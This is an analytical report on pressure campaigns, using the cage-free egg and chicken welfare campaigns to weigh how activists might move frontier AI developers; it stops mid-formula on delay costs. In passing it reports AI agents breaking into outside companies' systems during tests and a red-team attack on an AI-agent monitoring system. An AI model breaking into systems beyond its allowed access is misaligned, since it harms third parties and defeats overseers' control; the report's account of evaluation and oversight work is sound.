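# Frontier AI developers and consumer brands as targets of pressure campaigns

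## How a pressure campaign moves a consumer brand

A pressure campaign is an organised, public effort by outsiders to make a named company change one of its practices. The company is the target, and the specific change sought is the demand. Most campaigns work by naming and shaming, which means publicising the company's conduct so that customers, staff, investors or officials think worse of it. Campaigners press the firm directly instead of lobbying a government to change the rules for everyone. Baron and Diermeier (2007) call this "private politics". They reduce a campaign to a demand, a reward that the activists promise if the target agrees, and a harm that they threaten if it refuses.

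Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, are a less familiar target than clothing brands or restaurants. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; in China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Several are household names, as many supermarkets are, but how far the comparison holds depends on why campaigns against supermarkets worked. The best-documented case concerns eggs.

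### The cage-free egg campaigns

In early 2015 nearly all American laying hens lived in battery cages, wire enclosures stacked in tiers. *Corporate Campaigns for Animal Welfare*, a Founders Pledge review for charitable donors, reports that producers typically gave each bird 430 to 560 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper. That March, 6.4% of the national flock was cage-free, according to an Agriculture Department figure reported in the *New York Times* (Strom, 2015, *McDonald's Plans a Shift to Eggs From Only Cage-Free Hens*).

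Within two years most of the large American food companies had promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The fullest insider account is *Why Are US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* (2017) by Lewis Bollard, who handled farm-animal grants at Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. According to Bollard, the groundwork took far longer than the campaigns. For 15 years advocates had sent undercover investigators into egg farms, and national television broadcast some of the later footage. Students had pressed universities to drop caged eggs, which put pressure on the caterers that ran campus dining halls. California voters had passed an effective ban on battery cages in 2008, and the legislature extended it to every egg sold in the state from January 2015. A few fast-food chains had agreed to buy 2–5% of their eggs cage-free. Even these small promises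 led egg producers to build some cage-free barns, which made larger orders easier to fill later.

In 2011 the Humane Society of the United States struck a deal with the egg industry's trade association to seek a federal law requiring larger cages. Pork and beef producers lobbied against the precedent, Congress refused to pass the law, and the deal collapsed in 2014. The main animal advocacy groups turned their full attention to corporate egg buyers only after that.

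They did so by agreeing on one demand. Companies had previously faced several groups asking for different things, and Bollard credits the agreement with making the request look clearer and more reasonable. The groups also chose buyers for their size. Aramark, a catering company, expected to buy 230 million eggs in 2015, according to Fortune's (2015) account of the Humane Society's negotiating methods, so one commitment from Aramark could have the same effect as persuading a great many shoppers.

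Before campaigning publicly, advocates asked a company for a meeting. If it would not adopt a policy, they tried to show it the campaign they were about to launch, and many companies committed on seeing the plan. Those that held out could expect petitions, hostile comments on their Facebook pages, videos aimed at their customers, protests outside their shops and advertisements around their headquarters. In the hardest cases, Brad Pitt or Ryan Gosling wrote to the company. Advocates also praised companies in advertisements, which they placed in trade magazines that the next target's managers were likely to read.

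They also worked through the food business one sector at a time, so that each company would see its direct competitors give way. The caterers Aramark and Sodexo pledged first, in early 2015, and fast food companies followed. On 9 September 2015 McDonald's (2015) announced that its nearly 16,000 restaurants in the United States and Canada would use only cage-free eggs within ten years. Its American restaurants were buying about two billion eggs a year, and about 13 million of them, less than 1%, were cage-free. Taco Bell and Wendy's pledged in the following months.

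The grocers came next. In March 2016, Albertsons and Kroger promised to finish the switch by 2025. Supervalu, with 3,407 stores, set the same deadline later that month (Fortune, 2016), and Walmart, the country's biggest food seller, did so a week after that (Fortune, 2016). Four competitors choosing the same deadline within a few weeks looks like a cascade, in which each company's promise makes the next company's more likely.

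By April 2017, Bollard counted over 200 companies that had made pledges, including all of the top 25 grocers and 16 of the top 20 fast-food chains. He cited an Agriculture Department estimate that these pledges would affect about 225 million hens, roughly 70% of the non-organic flock. Earlier pledges had covered less than 5% of hens. Open Philanthropy had given four advocacy groups a total of $3 million for the campaigns.

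### What the money bought, and what the pledges were worth

Setting $3 million in grants against 225 million hens may overstate what the money achieved, because Open Philanthropy's grants arrived at the start of 2016, some months after McDonald's had pledged. Bollard himself wrote that "much or all of the success may have been inevitable" once companies had made those early pledges, but he also felt confident that the pledges would not have happened without the advocates. The two statements fit together if the hard part was moving the first few large companies, after which competition brought in many of the others. On that reading, the wave of pledges also depended on a decade and a half of investigations, campus organising and ballot measures, and the $3 million mostly helped it spread faster and more widely.

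Bollard was assessing his own employer's grants, and he did not set out the evidence for his causal claim. Founders Pledge also judged the campaigns instrumental after comparing timelines and interviewing people involved. McDonald's announcement instead credited customers' changing expectations and did not mention activists, but companies have an obvious reason to prefer that version. Still, chance and personality played some part. McDonald's had recently promoted the head of its British business, which already used cage-free eggs, to run the whole company, and British advocates contacted him.

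All of these numbers describe promises that no court could enforce. An earlier Open Philanthropy article relayed a forecast that companies would keep just under half of new animal-welfare pledges, and that forecast has held up reasonably well. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) reports that by June 2025 more than 2,700 companies worldwide had made pledges and over 1,400 had fulfilled them, including McDonald's and Costco. Walmart, Kroger and Target had backtracked. *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*, from Humane World for Animals (formerly the Humane Society), reports that Kroger missed its 2025 deadline. According to *Better for Animals*, an Animal Charity Evaluators evidence review last updated in September 2025, companies were reporting no progress on 58% of the 1,116 commitments due at the end of 2025.

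About 48% of the American egg supply was cage-free by March 2026, according to the campaigner Josh Balk in Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren't cage-free* (2026). A decade earlier the share was between 6% and 13%, depending on the source. Corporate pledges do not account for all of that increase, because about a dozen states passed cage-free laws in the meantime. Bollard and Buckland concede that those laws may have contributed more than the pledges to the progress of laggards such as Walmart and Kroger.

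### The decision rule

Why did companies that had ignored the issue for years give in within weeks of one another? The simplest form of Baron and Diermeier's model, which the online summary *Baron Diermeier (2006)* sets out, answers with one inequality. Write x₀ for what the company does now, x_D for what the activists demand, and π for the profit that goes with each. Let r be the promised reward and h the threatened harm. The company concedes if and only if

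π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h

Rearranging gives π(x₀) − π(x_D) ≤ h + r. The left side is the profit the company gives up by agreeing, and the right side is the harm it avoids plus the reward it collects.

From here on, this report uses a simpler version of the rule, in which a company concedes when the cost of concession is lower than the expected damage. The cost of concession is everything the company expects to lose by granting the demand, including ground lost to rivals. The expected damage is the loss the campaign would cause if the company refused, multiplied by the chance of that loss. The rule leaves out praise and other rewards, which were minor in the egg campaigns.

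Suppose switching to cage-free eggs would cost a restaurant chain an extra $2 million a year, and a campaign that caught the public's attention would cost it $10 million a year in lost sales, staff time and bad press.

| Situation | Cost of concession | Loss if the campaign catches on | Chance that it does | Expected damage | What the chain does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists approach; no rival has moved | $2m | $10m | 10% | $1m | Refuses |
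| Two rivals have pledged | $2m | $10m | 30% | $3m | Concedes |
| Activists ask it to drop breakfast instead | $40m | $10m | 30% | $3m | Refuses |
| Deadline arrives; activists have moved on | $2m | $10m | 5% | $0.5m | Lets the pledge lapse |

The chain and its eggs are the same in the first two rows, but in the second its rivals' promises have made it stand out, so a campaign is more likely to damage it. In practice, the rivals' orders would probably also lower its costs, because more barns would be converting. In the third row, even skilful campaigners would fail, because a certain loss of $10 million is still less than $40 million.

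The last row applies the rule again, this time to whether the company keeps its promise. A promise due in ten years costs almost nothing at first and ends the protests at once. When the deadline approaches, the chain compares the remaining cost with whatever pressure is left. Ahold Delhaize, the Dutch owner of Stop & Shop and Food Lion, seems to have made that comparison. Late in 2024 it pushed its 2025 deadline back to 2032. Activists then protested at its headquarters near Amsterdam and bought Super Bowl advertisements in New England. According to Vox, the company agreed in March 2026 to two-year benchmarks and annual progress reports, but it kept the 2032 date.

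The rule also explains the private warnings. In the model, a threat costs activists money only when the company refuses and they have to carry it out. Showing a company the campaign plan was therefore cheap, and every company that gave in at that stage left more money to pressure the next one. A threat still has to be believable, which is one reason the few expensive public fights mattered.

The size of the damage is harder to establish. Stanford University's *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (2021), a set of slides, reports a 4.7% fall in sales after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s and a $50 million loss to the clothing maker Fruit of the Loom from a 2009 boycott. The slides are from the "yes" side of a debate, so they probably show campaigns at their most effective. Managers act before anyone can measure the damage, based on what they fear it will be.

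Political scientists who study protest have reached a similar rule. In the *Conclusion* to his book on the American civil rights movement, Luders (2010) argued that one can generally predict a target's response from the relative size of two costs the movement imposes, the cost of disruption and the cost of conceding. The target gives way when the cost of disruption is high and the cost of conceding is low, and resists when the reverse holds. If both are high, it vacillates, mixing token concessions with negotiation and repression. A company facing a strong campaign and an expensive demand may well offer a gesture, which campaigners can mistake for a win.

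In *Vacillators or Resisters?*, Turner and De Fazio tested Luders's scheme on the Northern Ireland government's response to civil rights protests in 1968. William Craig, the minister of home affairs, faced heavy pressure from both the marchers and his loyalist supporters. The scheme predicts that he would waver, but he resisted throughout and lost his cabinet post for it. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the scheme should account for ideology and emotion as well as material costs. Craig may have been appealing to a different audience, since he later led a hard-line party of his own. One politician's case cannot settle the matter, so it is safer to treat the costs of conceding and of resisting as whatever the people in charge believe them to be. An executive who thinks a demand is wrong or dangerous will count that as a cost of conceding.

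### Conditions that favoured the egg campaigns

If the rule is right, the egg campaigns succeeded because several features of the food business kept the cost of conceding low or the expected damage high. The following sections check whether frontier AI developers share each feature. Animal Charity Evaluators compiled a similar list from campaign reports and expert interviews. It reports moderate confidence in the list because most of the evidence concerns hens in the United States and parts of the list rest on theoretical reasoning.

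**The demand was cheap to meet.** Cage-free eggs cost producers about 19 cents more per dozen, according to Vox, and companies had a decade to adjust. The demand did not require McDonald's to sell fewer breakfasts, and even the egg producers' association said it supported the company's decision. For an AI developer, the question is how much money and time a safety demand would take.

**American food retailing had many large, comparable companies.** A cascade depends on comparing a target with its peers, and each company has to be big enough to matter. Open Philanthropy's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) notes that the four largest grocers' share of the market rose from 13% to 33% after 1990. That still left dozens of chains that campaigners could pressure by pointing to their competitors. If a campaign failed at one chain, it could move to the next. An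 industry with only a handful of firms gives campaigners fewer wins to seek and fewer places to start.

**Shoppers could easily switch brands.** A customer disgusted by one chain's eggs could eat breakfast at another the same morning. It is less clear how many did. Bollard does not list a measured loss of sales among his reasons for the campaigns' success, and Vox reports that few consumers ever call a company to demand better treatment of hens. The campaigns seem to have worked because companies feared losing customers and were embarrassed by videos that clashed with their advertising. A business that earns its money from long contracts with other businesses may be less afraid of losing customers, so it matters who pays the AI developers. It also matters who funds them. Advocates in the egg campaigns bought shares, filed resolutions and won support from institutional investors, which works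 only if shareholders have votes and care to use them.

**Outsiders could check the cage-free standard**, because a barn either has cages or does not. Animal Charity Evaluators contrasts this with the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of welfare standards for chickens raised for meat, whose requirements are less visible and harder to explain to the public. Easy checking let campaigners name the companies that broke their promises, though it did not force companies to keep them, as the 2025 deadline showed. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) has a "Hall of Fame" that includes Hershey and Campbell's and a "Hall of Shame" for firms such as Land O'Lakes, which removed its policy and missed its deadline. Whether outsiders could check an AI developer's safety commitments in the same way depends on how precisely the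 company has written them.

Animal Charity Evaluators also says campaigners have an advantage when they can show that a company does not uphold the values it proclaims. Shoppers who had seen pictures of happy hens on the carton felt deceived by the footage. A company that has said little about its values gives campaigners fewer claims to disprove.

American grocers sell to the same shoppers and face the same press, so one that raised its standards had little reason to fear a competitor that campaigners couldn't pressure. But some companies that went cage-free in America have done much less in Asia. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from animal advocates that draws on the companies' own reports, says that 99.2% of the hotel group IHG's American hotels complied, compared with 0% in Greater China. Unilever reported 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America and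 7% in Asia and Oceania. Weak pressure explains only part of the gap, since cage-free eggs are also much scarcer in Asia. Still, the gap suggests that a concession won from an AI developer in California may not spread to one in Hangzhou. Campaigns also do worse where a product brings significant benefits to a state or its ruling party, according to Animal Charity Evaluators, and AI is more likely to do that than eggs are.

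## Count the companies that must be moved

The egg campaigners had hundreds of food companies to target. A campaign against AI developers has far fewer, though the exact number depends on which developers one counts.

California's SB 53, most of which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". According to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), a company qualifies if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and if it and its affiliates had revenue of $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the clearest candidates. Amazon and Microsoft easily pass the revenue test, but developers seldom publish how much computing power a training run used, so outsiders cannot be sure whether the two companies meet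 the computing threshold.

A second criterion, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, gives nearly the same answer. In September 2026, six companies signed the accord, a voluntary promise to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Nvidia mostly sells chips, so excluding it leaves the same five developers.

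Neither criterion handles Chinese developers well. SB 53's threshold is based on the computing power used to build a model, so a developer that got similar results with less would fall outside the law. A campaign that needs to move only the leading American developers has five to seven targets. If it must also move DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, it has around ten.

### Fewer places to start, more force at each

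Some smaller AI companies might be easy early wins, as the campus caterers were for the egg campaigners. Cohere in Canada and Naver in South Korea might well accept a demand that OpenAI rejects. But few people would think worse of OpenAI because Naver had accepted the demand.

A refusal by an AI developer also hurts a campaign more than a refusal by a single grocer did. If one of five developers refuses, the campaign is missing a fifth of the industry, and the other four have seen a rival refuse. Campaigners cannot say that everyone else has agreed until they have nearly finished.

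A short list of targets lets a campaign spend more on each company. Open Philanthropy's $3 million in cage-free grants comes to about $15,000 for each of the 200 companies that had pledged by 2017. The same sum would give a campaign $600,000 for each of five AI developers. This comparison somewhat overstates the campaigners' advantage, since a company of Google's size can spend far more on its response than a restaurant chain can.

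Press attention is also concentrated on a few companies, and campaigners do not have to pay for it. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A regional grocer could miss every deadline it set for its eggs without attracting similar coverage.

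### What one careless developer can undo

If Kroger switches to cage-free eggs and Walmart does not, the hens that supply Kroger still get out of their cages. Some AI safety measures also help when only one developer adopts them, but others protect people only if every developer does.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the distinction in a 1983 article on public goods, *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*. He imagined a low-lying island on which each citizen builds the stretch of sea wall along his own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so raising any other stretch protects nobody. If g₁, g₂ and so on up to gₙ are the contributions of n people, the total benefit G of something that adds up is

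G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

whereas the benefit of the sea wall is

G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

When companies harm their own users, a campaign can reduce the total harm one company at a time. If one developer stops its chatbot from giving dangerous advice to distressed teenagers, the teenagers who use that chatbot are safer whatever its rivals do.

Deliberate misuse is much closer to the sea wall case, where protection depends on the weakest section. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try every model and use the one with the weakest safeguards. This comparison holds only among models capable enough to help. If the careless developer is a year behind the others, the others' safeguards delay that misuse by a year.

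Accidents, in which a developer loses control of its own system, are harder to place. One bad accident could hurt everybody, which makes them look like a breach in the wall. But each developer that takes precautions removes one of the places where an accident could start. Suppose there are five developers of equal size, and each has a 10% chance of a serious accident in a given year, which precautions would cut to 1%. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 minus the product of each developer's chance of avoiding one. These figures are invented, but they show how differently the harms respond to the same run of concessions:

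| Developers that agree | Chatbot users protected | Chance of at least one accident | Can a malicious user still find an unguarded model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 41% | Yes |
| 1 | 20% | 35% | Yes |
| 2 | 40% | 29% | Yes |
| 3 | 60% | 21% | Yes |
| 4 | 80% | 14% | Yes |
| 5 | 100% | 5% | No |

Moving four developers out of five cuts the risk of an accident by two-thirds, but a malicious user can still turn to the fifth. The reduction is smaller if the fifth company is unusually reckless. If its chance of an accident is 40%, persuading the other four lowers the total risk only from 61% to 42%. The calculation also assumes that caution at one company does not tempt a rival to speed up, which many AI executives would dispute.

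A campaign about chatbots and children can count each company it moves as a gain. A campaign to keep dangerous capabilities away from everyone has to move every developer able to build them, so it depends heavily on whether one company's concession leads others to concede.

### How the safety frameworks spread

Two practices have spread from one frontier developer to another. The older is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments secured safety commitments from 16 companies. The companies agreed to publish frameworks. They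 also agreed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to a copy of the British announcement on Longterm Wiki.

Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve of the twenty had published safety policies by December 2025. All five leading American developers were among them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These include all three Chinese signatories. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

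All the leading American developers eventually adopted the practice, though this took much longer than the few weeks the big grocers took to comply. Their adoption is weaker evidence about naming and shaming. A nonprofit supplied the template and two governments collected the signatures, so the companies may have been responding to officials as much as to one another.

Companies also gave up little when they signed the frameworks. Each developer writes its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. METR found that all twelve frameworks described safeguards for deployed models, some form of oversight, and a process for updating the policy. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, a commitment that could cause a developer to fall behind its competitors. xAI's framework covered deployment but not development. Among companies that promise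 to act, some commit to deleting a dangerous model's weights (its trained parameters) and others only to pausing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Frameworks can also change. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had started the practice of publishing them, dropped its pledge to pause. *Silent Revision* (2026) collected every public version of the twelve frameworks and concluded that outsiders have difficulty following how and why companies change them.

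The spread did have one lasting effect, which was to give legislators something to copy. California's lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice" (reproduced in the dataset *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026), and they required every large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it. A company's promise may therefore help a campaign even if it doesn't last, because it can make a law easier to pass.

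### The race to invite evaluators in

The more recent practice is to embed outside evaluators in the company, with roughly the access that its own safety staff have. Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models from a distance before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of the idea and traces it to a pilot in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done.

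On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators whether or not rivals followed. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to give evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which commits their companies to very little. Six days later more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The conditions include editorial control for evaluators, protection from retaliation, and candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

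No large grocer matched a rival's promise within a day, but Altman had his own reasons for making his pledge. His company's agents had just caused a scandal, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic's models had also got into outsiders' systems during tests. The two companies faced the same embarrassment and might have chosen the same remedy without much influence on each other. Amodei's offer probably explains the timing and wording of Altman's pledge better than it explains why OpenAI was willing to make one.

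Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. Six METR employees received company laptops, desks and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks they are justified. METR is the only evaluator with these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that does narrower reviews for Anthropic, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with it. The September letter had asked companies not to choose evaluators with significant commercial ties to them.

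METR published its first results on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A company seeking only good publicity would hardly have invited that finding. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the arrangement. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

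OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its terms are narrower. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's six evaluators have four months. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts them, they must inform the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, said Sydney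 Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was pleased that the programme existed at all, since nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, but noticed that OpenAI linked it to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

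The demand was fairly easy for both companies to meet. Charnock and colleagues write that hosting evaluators takes staff time and brings the risk of leaked trade secrets and the chance that someone finds something embarrassing or illegal. None of that requires a developer to stop training a model or delay a release. Even so, OpenAI copied the promise within a day and then limited the parts most likely to turn up something unwelcome, such as informal talk with staff and findings about unreleased models. Campaigners who count pledges would score the two companies as equal. Transluce expects to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access, on terms the two have yet to settle.

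## Price the demand: cage-free eggs and AI safety constraints

Campaigners have little control over how much damage a campaign will do, but they choose what to ask for, and so how much agreeing will cost the target. Inviting outside evaluators was cheap, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer within a day. A pause in training would cost far more. Cage-free eggs give a useful sense of scale, because agricultural economists have measured the cost of removing cages in individual barns.

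### What cage-free eggs cost

The most careful comparison is Matthews and Sumner (2015), *Effects of housing system on the costs of commercial egg production*, which followed two flocks on a single American farm. The farm kept hens of the same breed in a conventional cage house, a cage-free aviary and an "enriched colony" house, which has larger cages with perches and nests, and used the same accounting for all three. A dozen eggs cost 67.0 cents to produce in the conventional cages, 75.6 cents in the enriched cages and 91.3 cents in the aviary. The aviary eggs cost 24.3 cents, or 36%, more per dozen than those from conventional cages.

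Feed was the largest expense and hardly differed between the two systems. Labour rose from 1.9 cents a dozen in the cages to 7.4 in the aviary, partly because workers had to pick up eggs laid on the floor. Young hens for the aviary also cost more because they were raised in a special barn that was more expensive to run. During the laying cycle, 13.3% of the aviary hens died, against 4.8% in the conventional cages. Buildings and equipment accounted for the biggest difference in cost. In 2011 prices, the cage house cost $2.97 million and held 199,680 hens, about $15 a hen, while the aviary cost $1.96 million and held 50,000, about $39 a hen.

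The 36% depends on the study's conditions and assumptions. The cage house was four times the size of the aviary, so its managers' time was spread over more birds. Matthews and Sumner charged 10% a year for interest and depreciation. At their alternative rate of 5%, the premium falls to about 19 cents, which is also the figure Vox gives. Trejo-Pech and Thompson (2021) point out in *Discounted cash flow valuation of conventional and cage-free production investments* that feed was also unusually expensive when these hens were laying.

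Trejo-Pech and Thompson updated the farm's figures and asked whether an investor would build an aviary. In 90% of their simulations, cages returned between 18.5% and 20.3% over each 15-month flock, and cage-free barns between 6.8% and 9.4%. They estimated that investors in the industry required a 9.4% return. Cage-free eggs would have needed a price 74% higher to be as profitable as caged ones, but the model assumed a 20% premium for the first flock.

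Farmers therefore had good reason to wait until a large buyer had promised to take the eggs. Producers likewise told Caputo, Lusk and colleagues (2023), in *The Transition to Cage-Free Eggs*, that they struggled to finance new barns without longer commitments from retailers. Egg and grocery trade groups supported that study, yet the producers it surveyed expected costs to be at least 8–19% higher, depending on the type of expense, well below the farm's 36%.

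Craig Morris, an Agriculture Department official, estimated that going cage-free would cost about $7 billion nationwide (Kowitt 2016, *Inside McDonald’s Bold Decision to Go Cage-Free*). The farm data make that plausible. Housing the 225 million hens covered by the pledges at $39 each would cost $8.8 billion. If farmers would have had to replace their old cages anyway, only the extra $24 a hen counts, and the total is $5.5 billion.

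The companies that signed the pledges did not have to build anything. They paid a higher price for eggs, and for a restaurant chain eggs are a small part of the business. McDonald’s (2024) reported that its American restaurants bought almost two billion eggs in 2023 and that it had finished the switch two years early. Two billion eggs is about 167 million dozen, so the yearly cost depends on which premium one uses:

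| Premium per dozen | Where it comes from | Yearly cost | Share of $130bn in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 cents | Vox | $32m | 0.02% |
| 24 cents | Matthews and Sumner, farm costs | $41m | 0.03% |
| 47 cents | Caputo and colleagues, market prices in November 2021 | $78m | 0.06% |

The $130 billion is the investing site Moomoo's figure for 2023 sales at all McDonald's restaurants worldwide, which is too large a base because the cost fell on the American ones. Even if American restaurants accounted for only a third of that total, the highest cost estimate would be less than 0.2% of their sales.

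McDonald's chose cage-free eggs over enriched cages, which add about a third as much to the price of a dozen as an aviary does. It had helped found the research coalition behind the farm study, and the results favoured enriched cages. According to Kowitt, the company chose cage-free because customers didn't know what an enriched cage was. A company can afford the version its customers will recognise when a demand costs a few hundredths of a percent of sales.

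### A harder demand from the same movement

Animal advocates also asked food companies to change how farmers raise chickens for meat. The Better Chicken Commitment, known in much of Europe as the European Chicken Commitment, requires slower-growing breeds, more space, natural light, perches and things to peck at. Standard breeds reach slaughter weight in about 35 days, and many go lame or develop muscle disease before then.

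Estimates of the cost vary with who commissioned them. Wageningen University & Research's *Impact of the European Chicken Commitment (ECC) broiler production system* estimates an average increase of 18.5% on the farm and 19.4% per kilogram of meat across six European countries. The consultancy ADAS, working for the European poultry trade body AVEC, estimated 37.5%. It also calculated that Europe would need 9,692 more poultry houses, costing €8.24 billion, according to Agriland's *Better Chicken Commitment may increase broiler production costs by 37.5%*.

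Poultry World's *Transition to European Chicken Commitment has a major impact* reports that AVEC said its study differed from earlier ones because it counted the cost of meat instead of live birds. That cannot explain the gap with Wageningen, which also counted meat but found about half the increase. Assumptions about farming practice also matter. In the Netherlands, the farm-level increase goes from 20.2% to 26.8% if farmers stop "thinning", which means sending part of a flock to slaughter a week early to make room for the rest.

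By the Wageningen estimate, better chicken adds a smaller percentage to production costs than cage-free eggs do, but the campaigns for it have gone much worse. In February 2026 eight British restaurant groups, whose 18 brands include KFC, Burger King, Nando's and Wagamama, left the commitment together. They set up a Sustainable Chicken Forum that does not require slower-growing breeds, according to Nation.Cymru's *Animal welfare row erupts as major food firms exit science-backed chicken pledge*. KFC had signed in 2019, Nando's in 2020 and Burger King in 2021, all with a 2026 deadline. The Humane League's British branch told The Ecologist that none of them had done anything since to change the breed.

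The percentage is misleading because it doesn't reflect how much of a company's business the demand affects. McDonald's sells plenty of food without eggs, but Nando's and KFC are chicken restaurants. Compassion in World Farming, the animal welfare charity behind *Tell KFC to stop serving Frankenchickens*, estimates that KFC buys around 40 million birds a year in Britain and Ireland. If each bird yields 1.5 kilograms of meat, Wageningen's average increase of 46 cents a kilogram comes to about €28 million, and ADAS's percentage would nearly double that. This is about what cage-free eggs cost McDonald's across the United States, but for a much smaller business.

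Cost still doesn't explain which part of the commitment the companies dropped. In the Dutch figures, giving birds more space adds more to costs than the extra feed that slower-growing breeds eat. Yet Nando's had met four of the six requirements and very nearly met the one on space, according to Compassion's letter in *Tell Nando's to stop serving Frankenchickens*. The companies objected mainly to the breed. A farmer can give birds more room by putting fewer in a barn, but a new breed also involves breeding companies and hatcheries.

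The companies said they could not find enough slower-growing birds. Such breeds make up only about 5% of British production, according to FarmingUK's *Fast-growing breed row erupts after firms quit Better Chicken Commitment*. KFC alone buys around 4% of the country's chicken, according to Eastern Eye's *KFC, Burger King and Nando's drop better chicken sourcing plans*, so it would have needed most of that supply. But cage-free hens were only 6.4% of the American flock when the egg pledges began, and farmers built more barns in response to McDonald's orders. The difference may be that McDonald's gave its suppliers ten years and then placed the orders.

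UKHospitality, the restaurants' trade body, also argued that slower-growing birds produce more greenhouse gas. Wageningen's figure of an 11% increase per kilogram of meat supports this. The argument gave the companies a respectable reason to leave, which nobody had offered the egg buyers. The meat demand was also harder to explain to the public, so the comparison with eggs cannot isolate the effect of price. It still suggests that campaigners should ask how much of a company's business a demand affects and how many other firms would have to change before the company could comply.

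Two other details complicate an explanation based only on price. M&S, Waitrose, Pret and Greggs stayed in the commitment, and KFC still promises to honour it in many other countries. Governments have begun to act as well. Plant Based News' *Frankenchickens* reports that Norway plans to phase out fast-growing breeds by 2027. In Denmark, nine political parties have pledged to work towards a ban, according to a campaigner's article in Restaurant Online, *Denmark is moving to ban frankenchickens. UK food businesses should take note* (2026). A ban does not make slower-growing chickens cheaper to raise, but it means a restaurant no longer has to worry that its competitors are buying cheaper birds.

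### What a delay costs an AI developer

Demands on AI developers become expensive when they take up time. A developer that releases its next model two weeks late loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in during those weeks, because customers keep paying for the current one.

Let R(t) be the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at time t. Suppose a delay of d years shifts the whole revenue curve, so that the developer earns at time t what it would otherwise have earned at t − d. Over the next T years it loses

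L = ∫₀ᵀ [R(t) − R(t − d)] dt ≈ d × [R(T) − R(0)]

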